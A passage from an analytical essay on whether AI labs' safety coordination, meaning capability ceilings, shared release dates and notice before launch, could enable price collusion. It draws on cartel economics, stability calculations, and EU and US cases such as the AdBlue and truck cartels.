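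A cost difference between labs raises the threshold because the lab with lower costs can still profit in a price war. Suppose two labs can charge up to $10 for a given amount of text, and one has costs of $4 while the other has costs of $5.50. If they split the market equally at $10, the cheaper lab earns an average of $3 on each unit the market buys. It can earn almost $6 by undercutting. In the price war that follows, it can charge just under $5.50 and keep every customer, for a profit of almost $1.50. Its threshold is therefore about (6 − 3)/(6 − 1.5), or 0.67, compared with 0.5 for two equal labs. A larger market share would give it less reason to cheat but give the other lab more, so even the best split lowers the threshold only to 0.57.

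Ivaldi and colleagues show that a better product has the same effect as a lower cost. The lab with the best model is therefore the hardest to discipline, and the lead changes often. Limits on computing power have a less certain effect. If all the labs are short of computing power, a cheater can't serve many extra customers, but its rivals can't take many away in retaliation either.

The prospect of entry raises the threshold. When Ivaldi and colleagues' calculation is extended to four firms, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.80 if there is a 25% chance in each period that a newcomer forces prices down to cost, and to 0.86 if the chance is 50%. Open-weight developers are already in the market, so their effect is partly different. A customer who can use a three-month-old model for little more than the cost of running it will pay only a limited premium for the newest one. This reduces the profits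 from collusion, but because it reduces C, D and P together, it may leave the threshold unchanged. Cheap outside models may therefore do more to limit the harm from collusion than to prevent collusion.

How often firms can respond to each other depends partly on their customers. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. A larger order makes cheating more tempting, and a longer wait until the next order delays the punishment. Large buyers of AI models can do something similar by committing their spending for a year at a time.

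Figures for each firm identify a cheater, but industry totals may not, and even detailed figures are of little use if they arrive late. The effect of transparency among labs therefore depends less on whether they disclose training plans than on what they would learn about one another's plans and how much sooner they would discover a deviation.

Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion should worry antitrust authorities less in markets driven by innovation. The chance that a new product will wipe out incumbents' profits effectively lowers their discount factor, because they may never receive the profits that collusion would protect. This is the best reason to doubt that frontier labs could collude at present. It is also the reason that a safety coalition could weaken most, since an agreed capability ceiling might make such a product less likely.

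*What Determines Cartel Success?*, a review of cartel research by Levenstein and Suslow (2006), reports a British study by the economist George Symeonidis which found that collusion was most likely in markets with moderate growth. Growth in demand should help collusion because it makes future profits large compared with the gain from cheating today, but very fast growth creates uncertainty and attracts newcomers. The market for AI models seems closer to the fast-growing case.

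### How long cartels last and why they end

Most evidence on real collusion comes from cartels, whose members agreed explicitly and often met for years, so it probably overstates what firms could achieve without talking. Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, points out that firms would not keep risking fines by meeting if they could do equally well without meeting.

The average life of a cartel ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across nine samples that Levenstein and Suslow compare. The ten-year figure comes from 40 legal Japanese export cartels that the government actively supported. Individual cartels can differ widely from the average. Among 42 international cartels that authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted much longer. Producers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, fixed prices for less than a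 year before their scheme ended because one large producer refused to cooperate. Producers of sorbates, a group of food preservatives, kept their scheme going from 1979 to 1997.

Cheating seldom ended the cartels that researchers have studied most closely. Levenstein and Suslow gathered case studies covering 50 periods of collusion in 19 industries. Entry by new competitors was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of these periods, and disputes over how to share the market or adjust the agreement were the main cause in about a quarter. War ended 15%, legal action ended a little over 10%, and cheating ended only three periods. In four other samples of international cartels, internal conflict accounted for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, but those figures combine cheating with open disagreement.

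Successful cartels rarely fought the long price wars in Green and Porter's model. When members of the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners, broke its rules, the others usually ignored the breach or matched it. Members treated the institute as a kind of court, where an accused firm could try to prove its innocence. Other cartels preferred to collect better information so that they would not have to punish firms on suspicion.

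Harrington uses European Commission decisions on about 20 cartels to describe how members monitored one another. Most of the cartels monitored sales more closely than prices. The five members of a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, reported their sales each month to a manager at the Japanese producer Ajinomoto, who prepared a table for their quarterly meetings. Members sometimes lied, and one of them, Cheil, later said it had consistently understated its sales. Some cartels brought in auditors, and the sorbates producers compared one another's reports with Japanese export statistics. In a graphite cartel, members added up their sales by passing round a calculator, so each firm learned the total but not its rivals' figures.

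Cartels usually dealt with overselling by requiring compensation. By the end of 1991, one member of a citric acid cartel had sold so far above its quota that it was due to buy 7,000 tons from another member, the American company ADM. The overseller resisted and complied only after the cartel's chairman intervened. The threat of harsher retaliation backed such arrangements. When the Korean lysine producer Sewon demanded a larger quota, ADM threatened to cut the American price and increase its sales in Korea fivefold.

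Cartels also had to stop members from competing on quality. Showa Denko, a member of a cartel in graphite electrodes for steelmaking, introduced a 28.75-inch electrode at the price of a 28-inch one. The market leaders told it to charge the 30-inch price or stop selling the new size, and Showa Denko withdrew the product. A related cartel in carbon and graphite parts required members to tell the others about any technically new design before quoting a price for it. Labs that notify one another of new models would be acting in an outwardly similar way, though for a different reason.

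In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow tested some of these patterns on 81 international cartels. About a third had a plan for compensating members whose sales fell short, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Firms may retaliate when a cartel is already failing, so the second finding does not show that retaliation causes cartels to break up.

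The study also found that firms close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, while changes in market interest rates made no difference. But Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, found that more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. Both results fit the theory's claim that impatience, meaning a low discount factor, undermines collusion, but the first links impatience to firms' finances and the second to interest rates. A lab that urgently needed revenue to pay for computing power would be a poor partner in collusion even if its rivals were patient.

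All these samples consist largely of cartels that someone discovered or that left good records. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates suggest that authorities uncover 10% to 33% of cartels. The hidden ones may be more stable than those researchers can study, or they may have ended before anyone noticed.

### Reaching an understanding

A discount factor above 0.75 makes collusion possible for the four labs but does not guarantee it. If firms are patient enough, the model allows any level of profit from zero up to what a monopoly would earn. Firms could sell at cost forever, for example, since none would gain by raising its price alone. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not predict which of these outcomes will occur.

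Firms that collude tacitly must settle on the same arrangement without talking. Two petrol stations can do this because they sell the same product at a visible price. When products are more complicated, firms may not even agree on what counts as cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a tacit understanding to avoid price cuts would also rule out quality improvements or a Christmas promotion. A lab would face the same uncertainty about a higher usage limit, a lower price for cached tokens or a better model at the old price.

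Even firms that talk to each other find this hard. The lysine producers agreed on a price in late 1992 without agreeing on how much each would sell. The price rose to $0.98 a pound, but by March 1993 it had fallen to $0.68. The cartel worked well only after the producers divided the market later that year. The sugar refiners met weekly, partly to settle questions that their original rules had not covered.

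One episode suggests that firms can learn to coordinate while it is legal and continue afterwards. From 1933 to 1935, the US government allowed industries to write "codes of fair competition" that exempted them from antitrust law. The economist Jonathan Baker concluded that steel producers learned to collude in those years and kept colluding, imperfectly, after the codes ended. Barbara Alexander found a similar effect across many industries, but Matthew Krepps showed that it disappeared when the comparison covered the same industries before and after. Krepps did find higher markups under codes in which firms agreed to disclose their prices to one another.

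The four labs' promises don't set a price or divide the market, so the labs would still have to work out both themselves. A capability ceiling could make it easier to settle on a price. Labs whose best models differ widely have no obvious common price, but if all four sell models just below the same ceiling, charging the same price is a natural choice.

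## Agreed ceilings on model capability

A capability ceiling could give the four labs more than a shared price. They would also avoid the cost of outdoing one another and have less reason to fear losing customers to a new model. How much they gained, and how much customers lost, would depend on what the labs agreed to limit.

### Kinds of ceiling

A ceiling on training compute limits the number of arithmetic operations a lab may use to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models whose developers have extra safety duties, whereas a ceiling would prohibit larger training runs. Labs could still compete on efficiency, because a lab that found a better training method could build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

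A ceiling on test scores removes that incentive. If no lab may release a model that scores above 80 on an agreed test, a lab with a better training method can use it only to reach 80 more cheaply. The labs would still compete on price, speed, reliability and anything the test doesn't measure.

A dangerous-capability threshold is narrower. The labs would test for particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and hold back any model that had them. Models could keep improving at other things, such as translation or bookkeeping. But a model that is good at repairing software is probably also good at finding ways to attack it, so the threshold could keep some valuable products off the market.

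The ceiling in the four labs' example limits what a model can do in automated AI research. Labs could instead limit how much of their own research they hand over to AI. That would leave products already on sale unchanged but delay later ones, a loss that customers would find hard to notice.

Any of these ceilings can be fixed or conditional. Under a conditional scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and similar ones. Other developers learn of the failure and pause comparable work. They all resume once they have met certain safety thresholds.

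In one version of an agreed ceiling, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor and makes no promise to its rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a court might still treat these contracts as a joint limit on output, because one lab's failed test would stop another lab's work. An independent auditor with objective tests would at least give the labs an argument for the rule of reason. If a law required labs to pause, those that obeyed it would not violate antitrust law.

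Labs might agree on a minimum safety standard, such as requiring every model to resist a certain set of attempts at misuse, while leaving each lab free to do more. Such a standard can act as a ceiling on capability for a while if nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models meet it. But a lab that solves the problem can launch its model without waiting for its rivals, so the labs have a reason to compete on safety. Under a fixed ceiling, a lab that learned to make a very capable model safe still couldn't sell it.

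### What the labs save by holding back

Suppose each of the four labs could train a better model for $60 million. A lab that did so alone would take customers worth $90 million in profit from the other three, and so gain $30 million. A lab that stayed behind while the others trained would lose more than $60 million. All four therefore train. Each keeps a quarter of the market and, if prices stay the same, ends up $60 million poorer, while customers get a better model. If the labs agreed on a ceiling instead, each would save the $60 million, but customers wouldn't get the better model. Between the world wars, light-bulb makers made a similar agreement to limit how long their bulbs lasted.

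The bargain appeals to the labs only if the better model would mostly shift existing customers from one lab to another. If it also brought each lab more than $60 million from new customers, all four would do better by training it.

How easily rivals can copy research also matters. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. A firm's research lowers its own cost per unit and, at no charge to the rival, lowers the rival's cost per unit by a fraction β of that amount. In one case each firm chooses its own research, and in the other the firms choose research together to maximise their combined profit but still compete on output.

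A firm that cuts its cost by $1 also cuts its rival's cost by β dollars, which helps the rival. But the firm then produces more, which lowers the market price and hurts the rival. The rival gains on balance if β is above one half and loses if it is below. Firms ignore this effect when they decide separately but take it into account when they decide together, so deciding together leads them to do more research if β is above one half and less if it is below.

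Let the market price be a − bQ, where Q is total output, and let each firm's initial cost per unit be A. A firm that cuts its own cost by x pays γx²/2 for the research. The firms then choose:

- separately, x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- jointly, x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The table uses a − A = $10, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| Spillover β | Cost cut, separate decisions | Cost cut, joint decisions | Effect of joint decisions on output |
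|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $2.63 | $1.59 | About 10% lower |
| 0.5 | $2.22 | $2.22 | None |
| 0.8 | $1.75 | $3.13 | About 19% higher |

Joint research can be good for customers, but it can be bad for them when spillovers are small. Many readers remember only the first result. A reversed inequality had obscured the second, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin corrected it in a 1990 erratum.

Spillovers between AI labs are probably substantial, since researchers change employers and open-weight developers catch up within months. But a lead of a few months is worth a lot in a market where customers switch quickly. If spillovers are large, labs that cared only about profit would want to do more research together, so a ceiling would cost them money and a safety motive would be easier to believe. A ceiling could be profitable if spillovers are small, whether or not the danger is real. We can't tell from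 the model which case applies, because it has only two firms and its research lowers costs instead of improving quality. The model does show that the usual defence of joint research doesn't apply to a ceiling, because a ceiling can reduce research but never increase it.

### The innovation hazard

A ceiling could also help the labs to collude on price, by weakening the obstacle that Ivaldi and colleagues saw in innovative markets. The innovation hazard, h, is the chance per period that a new product wipes out the profits on which a collusive understanding rests. A lab expects to receive next quarter's collusive profit only with probability 1 − h. It therefore values each dollar of that profit at δ(1 − h) today, and each dollar of the following quarter's profit at δ²(1 − h)². The term δ(1 − h) replaces δ throughout the stability condition, which for four labs becomes:

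δ(1 − h) ≥ 0.75

With a discount factor of 0.95 per quarter, the results are:

| Innovation hazard per quarter | Average wait for such a product | Effective discount factor | Can four labs sustain price collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 year | 0.7125 | No |
| 0.21 | 14 months | 0.75 | Just |
| 0.10 | 2.5 years | 0.855 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 5 years | 0.9025 | Yes |

If a ceiling cut the hazard from 0.25 to 0.05, the labs could sustain a high price that they couldn't before. These values are illustrative, as nobody has measured the hazard for AI models. A ceiling that applied only to a few dangerous abilities might barely change the hazard, because a lab could still win the market with a cheaper or more reliable model. But even a fall from 0.25 to 0.20 would be enough to sustain the high price in this example, since 0.95 × 0.80 is 0.76.

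Secret discounts make collusion harder to sustain here too. If rivals take k quarters to notice a discount, the cheater earns the higher profit for k quarters, and the condition becomes [δ(1 − h)]ᵏ ≥ 0.75. With a hazard of 0.05, the left side is 0.81 for two quarters and 0.74 for three. So even under the ceiling, price collusion would fail if labs could hide discounts for nine months. Year-long contracts with large customers might let them do so.

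Outside developers also limit the effect. Suppose the four labs account for 0.15 of the original hazard of 0.25, and outsiders for 0.10. The ceiling removes only the labs' part, and the effective discount factor rises to 0.855. But the outsiders would catch up during a long ceiling. If the labs could predict when, each would want to cheat just before that date and would expect the others to do the same, so the collusion might collapse much earlier. If governments also imposed the ceiling on outsiders, customers would lose this protection. But such a ceiling is the most likely to reduce the danger, because the coalition would not be giving outsiders the lead.

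The calculation keeps all the simplifications of the earlier four-lab model and treats the hazard as constant. It also leaves out the possibility that a lab will launch the winning product itself. That possibility doesn't affect a lab's decision to cheat on price if the lab is equally likely to win either way, but it would if a price war left the lab unable to pay for its next model.

### Whether similar models mean lower prices

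There is a good argument that a ceiling would make models cheaper. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Avner Shaked and John Sutton, 1982) studies firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. All customers prefer better quality, but richer ones will pay more for it. If two firms chose the same quality, they would undercut each other until neither made a profit, so they choose different qualities. One can then charge richer customers a high price while the other sells to the rest.

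A simplified version with two labs shows the size of the effect. Customers' valuations of the better model are spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month, and each customer values the other lab's model half as much. Serving customers costs nothing. When each lab chooses its most profitable price given the other's, the leader charges about $29 and its rival about $7. If customers value the weaker model 90% as much as the better one, the prices fall to about $6.50 and $2.90. If the models are equally good, both prices fall to zero. A ceiling that held the leader back until its rivals caught up would therefore lower prices and hurt the leader most.

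But Shaked and Sutton's firms set prices only once. Labs set them repeatedly, and a fiercer price war is also a more effective threat. Suppose two labs each spend $4 to produce a given amount of text. Customers will pay up to $13 for the better model and $10 for the weaker one. If the labs compete, the weaker lab charges $4, and the better lab charges just under $7 and makes every sale.

If the labs collude at $13 and $10 and split the market equally, the better lab earns an average of $4.50 per unit the market buys. It could earn almost $9 by undercutting, and it would still earn almost $3 during the price war that followed. Its threshold discount factor is therefore (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 0.75. If a ceiling made both models worth $10, competition would lower the price to $4. But neither lab would earn anything in a price war, so the threshold for colluding at $10 would fall to (6 − 3)/(6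 − 0), or 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.6, the labs could collude only under the ceiling.

Before the ceiling, customers paid $7 for a model worth $13 to them, and were $6 better off. Under the ceiling, they are $6 better off if the labs compete, and no better off if the labs collude. Without the ceiling, the weaker lab might later have caught up, and customers would then have paid $4 for a model worth $13. A permanent ceiling would deprive them of that extra $3 even if the labs never colluded.

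More detailed models give different answers on whether similar quality helps collusion. Jonas Häckner's *Collusive Pricing in Markets for Vertically Differentiated Products* (1994) found that collusion becomes easier as the firms' qualities get closer. Giulio Ecchia and Luca Lambertini's *Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion* (1997) studied firms whose costs per unit rise with quality, and found that a minimum standard makes collusion harder even though it brings the two products closer in quality. This cost assumption is realistic for AI, since more capable models generally cost more to run. But a minimum standard pushes up the weaker firm's quality, whereas a ceiling would hold back the better firm.

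A ceiling would probably lower prices at first among labs that compete as hard on price as these did in 2026. The risk of collusion would grow over time, as the labs got used to selling similar models and learned how their rivals respond.

### Computing power freed from training

A ceiling on training would also free some of labs' computing power. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its computing power for research and training and 40% to serve customers. If the ceiling let it shift to an even split, it could process 25% more text. Customers might get higher usage limits or lower prices. The labs could then argue that their agreement had increased output, measured by the amount of text processed, even though it limited model capability.

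A lab might instead move its chips to research that the ceiling doesn't cover, or buy fewer chips.

In October 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a California federal court, blaming high prices on a shortage of computing power (*Bryant v. Microsoft*). Bathaee, Wolinsky and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI had agreed to buy computing power only from Microsoft, which restricted the supply while it prepared its own competing product, Copilot. In June 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI buy from Google as well. The subscribers call this a natural experiment, saying that OpenAI's token prices immediately fell by 80% and that better models and image features soon followed.

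The subscribers themselves describe a price war that began when DeepSeek entered the market early in 2025, and that competition could have forced OpenAI to cut its prices anyway. The subscribers' own plans cost about $20 a month in both 2023 and late 2025, so their claim depends largely on whether they got a worse service for the money. If they are right about the cause, their case supports a ceiling on training, which would free computing power to serve customers, but it counts against any agreement that limited how much computing power the labs could buy.

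### The American smog case

Carmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have got into trouble for jointly holding back a technology. The American companies began by cooperating to reduce smog, and in 1955 they signed an agreement to share patents and technical data on pollution controls. According to a federal judge's opinion in a later lawsuit, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), no company could announce a new device or release information about it unless the others agreed.

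In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution controls. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes the device at the centre of the suit, which fed unburned gases back into the engine and cost customers $5 to $10. The department alleged that the companies could have fitted it a year before their 1963 models but agreed to wait. It also accused executives of lying when they said new exhaust controls were technologically impossible for all 1966 models. The department said the companies introduced those controls only because outside firms had developed similar devices. The government had encouraged the carmakers to work together on pollution, and Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage such cooperation.

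No court decided whether the carmakers had broken the law. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The government and the carmakers then negotiated a settlement, and the carmakers refused any clause admitting liability. The consent decree took effect in October 1969. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) replaced its terms with a version that lasted another five years. The 1982 version prohibited agreements to limit the development of pollution controls or delay their installation, but allowed lawful joint research.

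States and cities then asked the courts to order the companies to fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. They conceded that they would not prove any specific delay. Judge Real assumed that the companies had agreed to delay, but still dismissed the claims because antitrust law is meant to protect competition, not to clean the air. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), it relied on the plaintiffs' admission that the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense". That reasoning concerned remedies, but it could cause trouble for AI labs, because a court that doesn't count air pollution as an antitrust harm may not count improved safety as an antitrust benefit either.

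### The AdBlue decision

The European case came closer to a capability ceiling, and it ended in fines. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm health. Some diesel cars remove them by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. EU law set a minimum level of cleaning, and carmakers could exceed it by using more fluid.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. From June 2009 to October 2014, they coordinated AdBlue tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). Together these figures limit how much fluid a car can use. For example, a 16-litre tank that must last 16,000 kilometres allows an average of one litre per 1,000 kilometres. The companies also exchanged their assumptions about average consumption. Like a ceiling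 on training compute, the agreement restricted an input, which discouraged firms from using more of it to make a better product.

The Commission fined the companies €875,189,000 in July 2021. Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €372 million. Daimler had revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €727 million. EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* quotes Margrethe Vestager, then head of EU competition policy, as saying the case was about how "legitimate technical cooperation went wrong". DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that she also said consumers had lost the chance to buy less polluting cars.

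Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that this was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% for that reason. But Article 101 expressly mentions limits on technical development, and the Commission treated the agreement as a restriction "by object", meaning one so harmful by nature that the Commission didn't have to prove any effect on the market. It dropped a charge about filters for petrol cars for lack of evidence.

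This made BMW's main defence much less useful. BMW Group says in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that it consistently built its tanks well above the agreed sizes, that most of its cars had two tanks, and that the Commission acknowledged this. If so, BMW's customers may have lost little from the agreement. The agreement was still illegal, because one that is restrictive by object breaks the law even if nobody carries it out. Labs that signed a capability ceiling and then ignored it could likewise be breaking EU competition law.

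Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, the labs would be holding back one they believed to be dangerous. This moral difference is important, and it may also help the labs qualify for the exemption in Article 101, as washing-machine makers did when they agreed to stop selling their least efficient machines. But a fixed ceiling still limits technical development. The closest parallel to the AdBlue agreement would be a promise among labs not to make their models safer than the law requires.

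The Commission's competition department also wrote to the carmakers about eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal decision. Six of the eight have fairly close equivalents among AI labs:

| What the carmakers did | Why the department accepted it | Possible equivalent for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a shared software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each company set up the software for its own cars | Shared software for safety tests |
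| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Each company remained free to develop other technologies | Joint research on one safety method |
| Standardised the opening of the AdBlue tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent loss of cleaning | A common format for test results |
| Wrote joint specifications for parts | These set minimum requirements that any company could exceed | Minimum safeguards against misuse |
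| Discussed the supply of AdBlue to drivers | The companies needed a refill network, and could share demand data only as anonymous totals | Anonymous industry totals for computing power |
| Prepared a common position on future emissions laws | They sought only to influence the law, and could not use the talks to coordinate their market conduct | A joint proposal for a legal ceiling |

The department also accepted talks about quality standards for AdBlue and about warnings to refill the tank.

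A joint proposal for a legal ceiling looks like the safest way for labs to get one. They could argue for it together, and if a government adopted it, they would be obeying the law instead of keeping a promise to one another. Until then, each lab would have to decide for itself how capable a model to release. If the labs began following the proposal before it became law, a competition authority could treat the talks behind it as evidence of an agreement.

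## Shared release dates and notice before launch

Release coordination usually does less direct harm to customers than a capability ceiling, because it delays models instead of limiting how capable they can be. But it could do more harm by making collusion easier, since a lab that tells its rivals when it will launch gives up surprise, which is much of the advantage of moving first.

### Four kinds of delay

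People who call for slower releases often fail to distinguish between four arrangements that affect competition quite differently. Suppose lab A finishes a model on March 1 and lab B finishes a similar one on April 15.

| Arrangement | A launches | B launches | A's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | March 1 | April 15 | 45 days |
| Common launch date of May 1 | May 1 | May 1 | None |
| Minimum wait of 30 days after finishing | March 31 | May 15 | 45 days |
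| 30 days' notice to rivals | March 1 | April 15, or sooner if B hurries | Up to 45 days, but B can prepare |
| Pause if a model fails a safety test | When A passes | April 15, unless B pauses too | A may lose it |

A common launch date removes the reason to rush. If a lab can't launch before May 1, it loses nothing by spending March and April on safety tests. But matching dates don't prove that labs coordinated. Ordinary rivalry could equally explain the same-day launches by OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026.

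A minimum wait gives the lab and outside testers time with the finished model, and everyone else time to prepare. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was referring to this second benefit when he said on a podcast that AI development might need pacing so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, Axios reported. Because A and B both wait 30 days, A keeps its whole lead.

Advance notice of a launch lets a rival lab check whether its own models have the same dangerous ability, and protect its systems against attacks that the new model makes easier. It also reassures labs that nobody is about to launch in secret, which helps if they would otherwise cut testing short for fear of launching second. But an outside evaluator could warn the rival about a dangerous ability without revealing the launch date.

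Only the pause is a response to a problem with a particular model. A lab can pause or restrict a model on its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI decided to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, because the model had reached a "critical" threshold. A lab that does this alone may fall behind, so the coordinated pausing scheme would also stop comparable work at other labs.

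The second promise in the four labs' example combines 30 days' notice with a shared earliest release date, the two arrangements that do most to shrink a head start.

### Why a head start matters

A lab pays to train a better model upfront and recovers the money mainly while no rival has one as good. In the earlier example, a lab spent $60 million on a better model and won customers from its rivals worth $90 million in profit. Suppose it earns that $90 million evenly over a 90-day head start. If giving 30 days' notice lets rivals catch up 30 days sooner, the lab earns only $60 million, just enough to cover its spending, and has no reason to train the model. A notice rule could therefore have much the same effect as a capability ceiling, even though no lab has promised to hold back.

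American courts have protected a firm's head start even when the firm was a monopolist. In 1972 Kodak launched a pocket camera that used a new film format, the 110. Berkey, a smaller camera maker, argued that Kodak should have told its rivals early enough for them to launch at the same time. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1979) and held that the first firm to design a new format "has a right to the lead time that follows from its success". It reasoned that a duty to tell rivals would weaken the incentive to innovate, and that firms could not know how much to disclose or when. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented when the Supreme Court declined to review the case, found it hard to understand how a law that promotes competition could require a company to reveal its launch plans to a competitor.

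The case also shows that advance notice may be worth little. Berkey paid Kodak $60,000 for specifications and launch dates, and received them just under two months before launch. It still didn't sell a 110 camera until late 1973, and its hastily designed first models were defective. Kodak sold 5.1 million of the cameras that year, while its competitors together sold just over 800,000.

Two months was too short to design a camera, and it is too short to plan and train a frontier model from scratch. But a lab may already be testing a model that it can release early, and it can prepare a price cut in days. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A month's notice could therefore use up a large part of a lab's lead.

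### The head-start calculation

Notice can also make collusion on price more stable. Suppose the four labs are charging a collusive price, and one launches a new model at a price low enough to attract every customer. That lab has the whole market for a fraction f of a quarter, until its rivals match the offer. Prices then fall to cost.

At $100 million a month, the labs together earn $300 million a quarter, or $75 million each. The deviating lab earns $300 million × f and then nothing. In the stability condition, C is therefore 75, D is 300f and P is zero, which gives:

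δ ≥ (300f − 75)/300f = 1 − 1/(4f)

| Head start | f | Required discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 91 days | 1 | 0.75 |
| 79 days | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 73 days | 0.8 | 0.6875 |
| 61 days | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 46 days | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 23 days | 0.25 | 0 |

In the last row, cheating earns the lab no more than its usual share for the quarter, so even a lab that cared nothing about the future would keep charging the high price.

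With a discount factor of 0.95 and an innovation hazard of 0.25 per quarter, each lab's effective discount factor is 0.7125. That is too low to sustain collusion when a cheater has the market to itself for a full quarter, but high enough once this head start shrinks to 79 days, only 12 days less. If rivals could make full use of 30 days' notice, the head start would be 61 days and collusion would hold easily. Notice might therefore be enough to sustain collusion without any ceiling on capability.

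A lab willing to break an understanding on price could also break its promise to give notice, but breaking that promise would do it more harm. Few people would blame a lab for cutting its prices, whereas a lab that launched without notice would have broken a safety promise and would have to explain this to its staff and to governments. The notice rule thus penalises one way of cheating, rather like the penalty contract in Salop's example.

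Notice before launch doesn't stop a lab from secretly offering large customers a discount on a model it already sells, and open-weight developers outside the coalition would give no notice of their launches. The calculation also assumes that the new model wins every customer at once, although many businesses take weeks to switch. The 12-day figure is therefore best read as a sign of how sensitive the result is when labs are already close to the threshold.

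A 30-day minimum wait doesn't change f as long as rivals don't learn when a lab's wait began. A common launch date reduces f to zero for any lab whose rivals are also ready.

### The truck cartel

European truck makers coordinated launch dates and prices for 14 years. Daimler, DAF, Iveco, MAN, Scania and Volvo/Renault made more than 90% of the medium and heavy trucks sold in Europe. EU emission standards in these years, Euro III to Euro VI, required progressively cleaner engines, each by a set date. Makers could sell compliant trucks earlier.

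Senior managers began meeting in January 1997 and discussed planned increases in list prices, when to introduce the cleaner engines, and how to pass on the cost to customers. In its judgment on Scania's appeal, the EU's General Court (2022) set out the European Commission's finding that the makers had sometimes agreed not to introduce a technology before a certain date, which the Commission called "coordinated delay". The makers agreed not to sell trucks meeting Euro III, the first of the standards, until the law required them, and settled on a range for the extra charge, according to The Mover's *Summary of European Commission settlement decision in truck cartel case*.

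The common launch date and the extra charge supported each other. A maker that launched a cleaner truck early might have sold it without the charge to win customers, and the others would have had to respond. With a common date, every maker could add the charge at the same time.

The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object and in July 2016 imposed fines totalling €2.93 billion on the companies that settled, including just over €1 billion on Daimler. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Scania refused to settle, was fined €880.5 million in 2017, and lost its final appeal in February 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Cartel on the truck market* (2024).

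These fines covered price coordination as well as timing, so they don't show how the Commission would have punished an agreement on dates alone. The AdBlue decision shows that it will fine companies for restricting technical development even when they haven't colluded on price. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines truck producers € 2.93 billion for participating in a cartel* (2016), the truck makers were not trying to evade the emission standards. Labs could also meet every legal safety duty and still break competition law by agreeing when to launch. In *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on fining Scania for participating in trucks cartel* (2017), Vestager said that truck makers should compete to bring cleaner technology to market as early as possible.

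### Holding back news of a software flaw

Agreed delay is ordinary practice in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and keeps the details secret while the maker writes a fix, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Publishing at once would help attackers before users could protect themselves. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to produce a fix. Without a deadline, the maker might never write one.

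Competitors sometimes have to keep such a secret together. In 2017 Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about serious flaws in their processors, later named Spectre and Meltdown. The chip designers and several large software and cloud companies prepared fixes in private until January 2018. The secrecy made users safer, but it also gave the companies in the group an advantage, because some smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws only when the public did and had to start work when their larger competitors were already well prepared.

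AI may create more situations of this kind. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a letter about a "defenders' window", a period when AI can help people fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories also expected more AI-assisted attacks within months. If a new model can find flaws faster than software makers can fix them, a short delay before its general release serves the same purpose as delaying publication of a flaw.

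### The cryptography statement of December 2026

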